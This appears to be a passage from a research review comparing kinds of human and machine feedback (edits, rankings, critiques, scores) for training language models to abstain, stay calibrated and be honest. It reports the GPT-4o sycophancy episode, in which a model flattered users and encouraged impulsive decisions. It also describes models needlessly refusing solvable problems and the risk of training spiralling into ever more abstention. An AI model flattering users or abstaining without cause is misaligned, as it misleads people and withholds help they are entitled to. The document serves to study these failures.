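A developer who can't teach a behaviour with edits could collect another kind of feedback. Several research groups have compared what models learned from different kinds of feedback on the same task. Most of these comparisons measured general quality, such as the share of good replies, so they offer only indirect evidence about honesty or abstention.

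### Several kinds of feedback on one task

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold over 14,000 conversations with chatbots that could search the internet. The workers marked each reply good or bad. If it was bad, they described the problem and chose whether the cause was a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. They then supplied a better query, pointed out the relevant result, or wrote a better reply.

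The researchers trained two chatbots on different parts of this feedback, and new workers judged the results:

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad labels (best method) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Rewritten replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
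| Corrections to the step that failed, plus good/bad labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Training on rewritten replies worked better than training on labels for BlenderBot 2 but worse for SeeKeR, so neither is better in general. The amounts of data also differed, since every reply in the first round of training data had a label but workers had rewritten only about one in six. Workers also didn't have to keep their changes small, so the results are weak evidence about minimal edits.

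Correcting the failed step worked better than rewriting the reply. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for the Little Wenlow library because it searched for the wrong town, correcting the query teaches it something it can use for the next library, which correcting the date doesn't do.

Comments did worst, possibly because the researchers trained the chatbots to predict the comments rather than act on them. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) used the same conversations but trained a second model to rewrite bad replies according to the comments. They kept only a fifth of the human corrections because users of real products rarely write them. Adding the model's rewrites to the training data worked better than using the human corrections alone. Some comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", were useless for rewriting because they gave no hint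 of a better reply.

Scores are also less common in practice than in experiments. Shi and colleagues report that users of a deployed chatbot gave a thumbs up or down to only 5–6% of its messages.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) compared critiques with rankings and with summaries people wrote from scratch. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, one annotator compared two machine-written summaries, described the worst fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A model then rewrote the faulty summary five times, and the researchers kept the rewrite that seemed to follow the critique best.

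They fine-tuned GPT-3 on each set of texts and asked people to compare its summaries with the human-written ones. People preferred the model's summaries 31.3% of the time when it was trained on rewrites, 28.9% when it was trained on human summaries, and 27.3% when it was trained on the unrevised machine summaries. These gaps are small relative to the standard errors of 1.7 points. Using a reward model trained on the rankings to pick the best of 64 summaries beat all three, though generating 64 summaries for every post takes a lot of compute. Applying that reward model to the version trained on rewrites gave the best result, 50.8%.

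The rewriting model fixed the most important fault 30.8% of the time without a critique and 49.6% of the time with one. This rose to 57.4% when the researchers picked the best of five rewrites, so more than two in five of the rewrites used for training still had the fault. The researchers also tested the model on something close to a minimal edit, removing up to three named words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right only 38.5% of the time, though current models are presumably far better at this.

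*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk. A program produced all the feedback. It corrected a stretch of behaviour by having an expert agent start from the same position, and kept the expert's attempt only if it was better. The other five kinds were scores, comparisons, demonstrations, and two kinds of description. One gave the average reward for a group of similar situations, and the other identified the better of two such groups.

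Descriptions generally worked best, and comparisons had no clear advantage over other kinds of feedback. This is mildly encouraging for critiques, because a critique, like a description, can cover a whole class of cases. But the program knew the true reward, and nobody has equally good information about whether a language model is honest. Combining all six kinds didn't always help. On one task it matched the best single kind, and on another it did no better than the average of the six.

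### What a critique adds to a score

A score leaves out the reasons for a judgement. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. A grader might give both 0.8, although they need different changes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from the full text to a single number.

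In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the discarded words matter. An eight-billion-parameter model attempted a task, received a critique from a much larger model, and tried again. The researchers then trained the model to be more likely to give its good second attempts as first answers, so that it wouldn't need a critique after deployment.

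On logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, this method raised accuracy from 6% to 80%, compared with 37% for reinforcement learning on scores alone. On a set of maths problems, the advantage was much smaller, at 54.8% against 52.6%. The method did worse on both when the researchers replaced each critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so having a second attempt explains only part of the gain.

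The method weights each second attempt by how much better it did than the first attempts:

$$A_i = R(\text{second attempt } i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(\text{first attempt } j)$$

Suppose a model makes four first attempts at a puzzle and wrongly claims each time that it has no solution. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from these attempts, because all four earn 0 and none is better than average. If the model then solves the puzzle in three of its four second attempts, each of those three earns 1 and has a weight of 1, so training makes those solutions more likely. Song and colleagues saw critiques break a model's habit of calling every problem infeasible. That habit is a form of needless abstention, so critiques might also help with the abstention trap. They didn't test whether critiques can teach a model to stop guessing.

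Luo and colleagues keep the critique in the training data. They put it in front of the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. After training, a developer can put a favourable critique there and get an answer likely to earn it. In the ideal case, the model follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, critique}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{critique} \mid \text{prompt, answer})$$

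Suppose a model admits that it doesn't know a library's opening date in 5% of its answers. A critic writes "honest about its limits" on 80% of those admissions and on 10% of the answers that give a date. If the developer asks for an answer that would earn this critique, the share of admissions rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

But if the critic can't tell which dates the model knows, admissions will also become more common for libraries whose dates it does know.

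This method averaged 38.7% on five maths tests, about the same as the 38.4% for GRPO, which trains on scores. It did teach the model to respond to critiques of a whole answer. On one maths test, the model scored 68.5% when the researchers asked for work that would earn praise and 17.1% when they asked for work that would earn a scathing review.

Training became unstable when the critiques praised concise answers. The model wrote shorter answers, which earned more praise, and training shortened them further. Praise for caution could plausibly make the model abstain more and more often in the same way.

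In both of these studies, models wrote the critiques, and a critique can be wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked models that compare two answers and explain their choice. Even among leading models, 20–30% of the correct choices came with a flawed explanation. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the critiques that people preferred didn't always lead to better rewrites. Tayal and colleagues add that a model trained to follow critiques may also follow mistaken ones. For example, a reader who wrongly believes the library opened in 1912 could persuade such a model to change the correct date.

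### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o's flattery

Scores from users can shape a global trait, though not always as the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

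For example, suppose the total reward is the primary reward plus *w* times the thumbs reward, and a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 0.5 higher on thumbs. Training then favours the flattering answer when *w* is above 0.4. No user has to ask for flattery, and a thumbs up doesn't show whether the user liked an answer because it was right or because it agreed with them.

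It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs data. OpenAI described its assessment as early, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more generally that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. It judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trials probably had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later reduced much of the harm by changing the model's system prompt, then began to restore the previous version three days after completing the rollout.

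Edits might not have prevented this. A user who enjoys flattery has no reason to delete it, so a reward based on the size of edits would also have favoured flattering answers. But someone preparing a text for other readers might cut a flattering line, and the developer could then see exactly what to remove.

### Which kinds can express which behaviours?

A person ranking answers can prefer an abstention only if one candidate abstains. If a model abstains with probability *a*, two independent samples contain exactly one abstention with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). The small Granite model abstained on 0.03% of maths problems before training, so only about one pair in 1,700 would include a choice between answering and abstaining. An editor can write "I don't know" even if the model never does. A developer using rankings can add an abstaining answer to some pairs.

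A critic can state a rule that no single edit makes explicit, such as "say so when you have no source", but someone then has to turn the rule into training data, and the model has to learn when to apply it. A score can reward abstention by the right amount, but it can't show the model how to word an abstention, so the model has to produce some on its own before the score can reward them.

In the table below, "shown" means researchers trained a model on this kind of feedback, or a close machine-made substitute, and the behaviour improved. "Argued" means only reasoning supports the claim.

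| Behaviour | Edit | Ranking | Critique | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes, if a reviewer replaces the harmful draft. Shown with a model's rewrites, not with minimal human edits. | Yes, if one candidate refuses and the other complies. Shown. | Yes, if the rewrite follows it. Shown, though rewriting without a critique worked about as well. | Yes, if it counts safety as well as helpfulness. Shown. |
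| Abstention | Yes, if the editor knows when the model is guessing. Shown with answers that researchers wrote after testing the model, not with human edits. | Yes, if one candidate abstains. Partly shown, since preference training made one open model abstain more in most situations. | Yes, by stating when to abstain. Argued. | Yes, if abstaining has its own value. Shown, though some models ended up always or never abstaining. |
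| Calibration | Only over many edits, matched to the model's uncertainty. Partly shown with machine-made edits. | Only if the pairs cover both missing and needless hedges. Partly shown with constructed pairs. | Only if the critic has checked many answers. Argued. | Yes, if a scoring rule compares confidence with correctness. Shown. |
| Correcting a false premise | Yes, by adding a sentence, if the data also include true premises. Shown with complete written answers, not with edits. | Yes, if one candidate objects and other pairs penalise needless objections. Argued. | Yes, by naming the false assumption. Argued. | Yes, if needless objections lose points. Argued. |
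| Honesty | Only with separate evidence of what the model believes. Partly shown with admissions that researchers wrote, argued for edits. | Only with the same evidence. Argued. | Only with the same evidence. Argued. |

Scores have the strongest experimental support for teaching abstention and calibration, but most of those scores came from an answer key, not from users. The evidence that critiques can teach these properties is limited because researchers have mostly tested critiques on puzzles, maths and writing, where the critic can judge an answer just by reading it.

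The honesty row has the same condition throughout, because people who see only the text can't tell what the model believes.

### Giving editors more ways to respond

Combining training losses, as Misra and colleagues did, can't supply a judgement that editors had no way to express. To capture that judgement, the developer has to change how people can respond to a draft.

The simplest change is to add a discard option. Researchers have tested one in robot simulations, where it helped the learner as long as people used it deliberately. The nearest example in a language product is Cursor's reward for accepted and rejected suggestions, which taught the Tab model to make fewer unwanted suggestions. Nobody seems to have tested whether discarded answers can teach a model to admit ignorance. The clinicians in Groningen often discarded a draft and then wrote their own reply, so a discard button would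 need to distinguish "I'll write this myself" from "there should be no answer here".

A developer could also ask for a reason with each edit, to distinguish between rules that would lead to the same change. CH-Wang and colleagues collected reasons for the spans their annotators marked, but they didn't measure what the reasons contributed.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether reasons help, using rankings. They trained models to compare two answers and write a critique. A right choice earned 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main points matched a human critic's, and a wrong choice earned 0. Two models trained this way chose the better answer more often than versions rewarded only for the right choice.

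Collecting a reason for every judgement may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also trained another model on a limited set of human critiques to predict the bonus for examples that had no critique. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all the examples. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly combines a small set of human critiques with a larger set of plain preferences. If this carries over to edits, developers might only occasionally need to interrupt users to ask why they made a change.

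Researchers have tested critiques followed by rewrites more than any other combination. Scheurer and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Constitutional AI all used this design, which suits faults that take a lot of work to fix. If an answer contains a long invented history of the library, a critic can write "none of this has a source" in a few seconds, and a model can replace the whole page. The developer still has to check that the rewrite follows the critique. Constitutional AI produced refusals this way, but the other two experiments didn't test abstention.

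A separate score for abstaining works when the scorer has the right answers. A developer could try to infer those answers from edits, treating a date the reader corrects as wrong and a date the reader leaves alone as right. The three-valued score would then give −1 for a corrected date, 1 for an untouched date, and 0 for "I don't know", even if the reader fills in the date.

No experiment seems to have tested this combination, and missed errors would distort it. Suppose readers leave every right date alone but also leave 40% of the wrong ones. If the model's date is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

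$$p + (1-p)(0.4 - 0.6) = 1.2p - 0.2$$

This is positive whenever *p* is above one sixth, so the model would learn to answer when it is only 17% sure, instead of 50%. Raising the penalty for a corrected date from 1 to 7/3 would restore the 50% threshold. To set that penalty, the developer would need to know what share of errors readers miss, and could estimate it by planting errors in a few test drafts and counting how many the readers correct.
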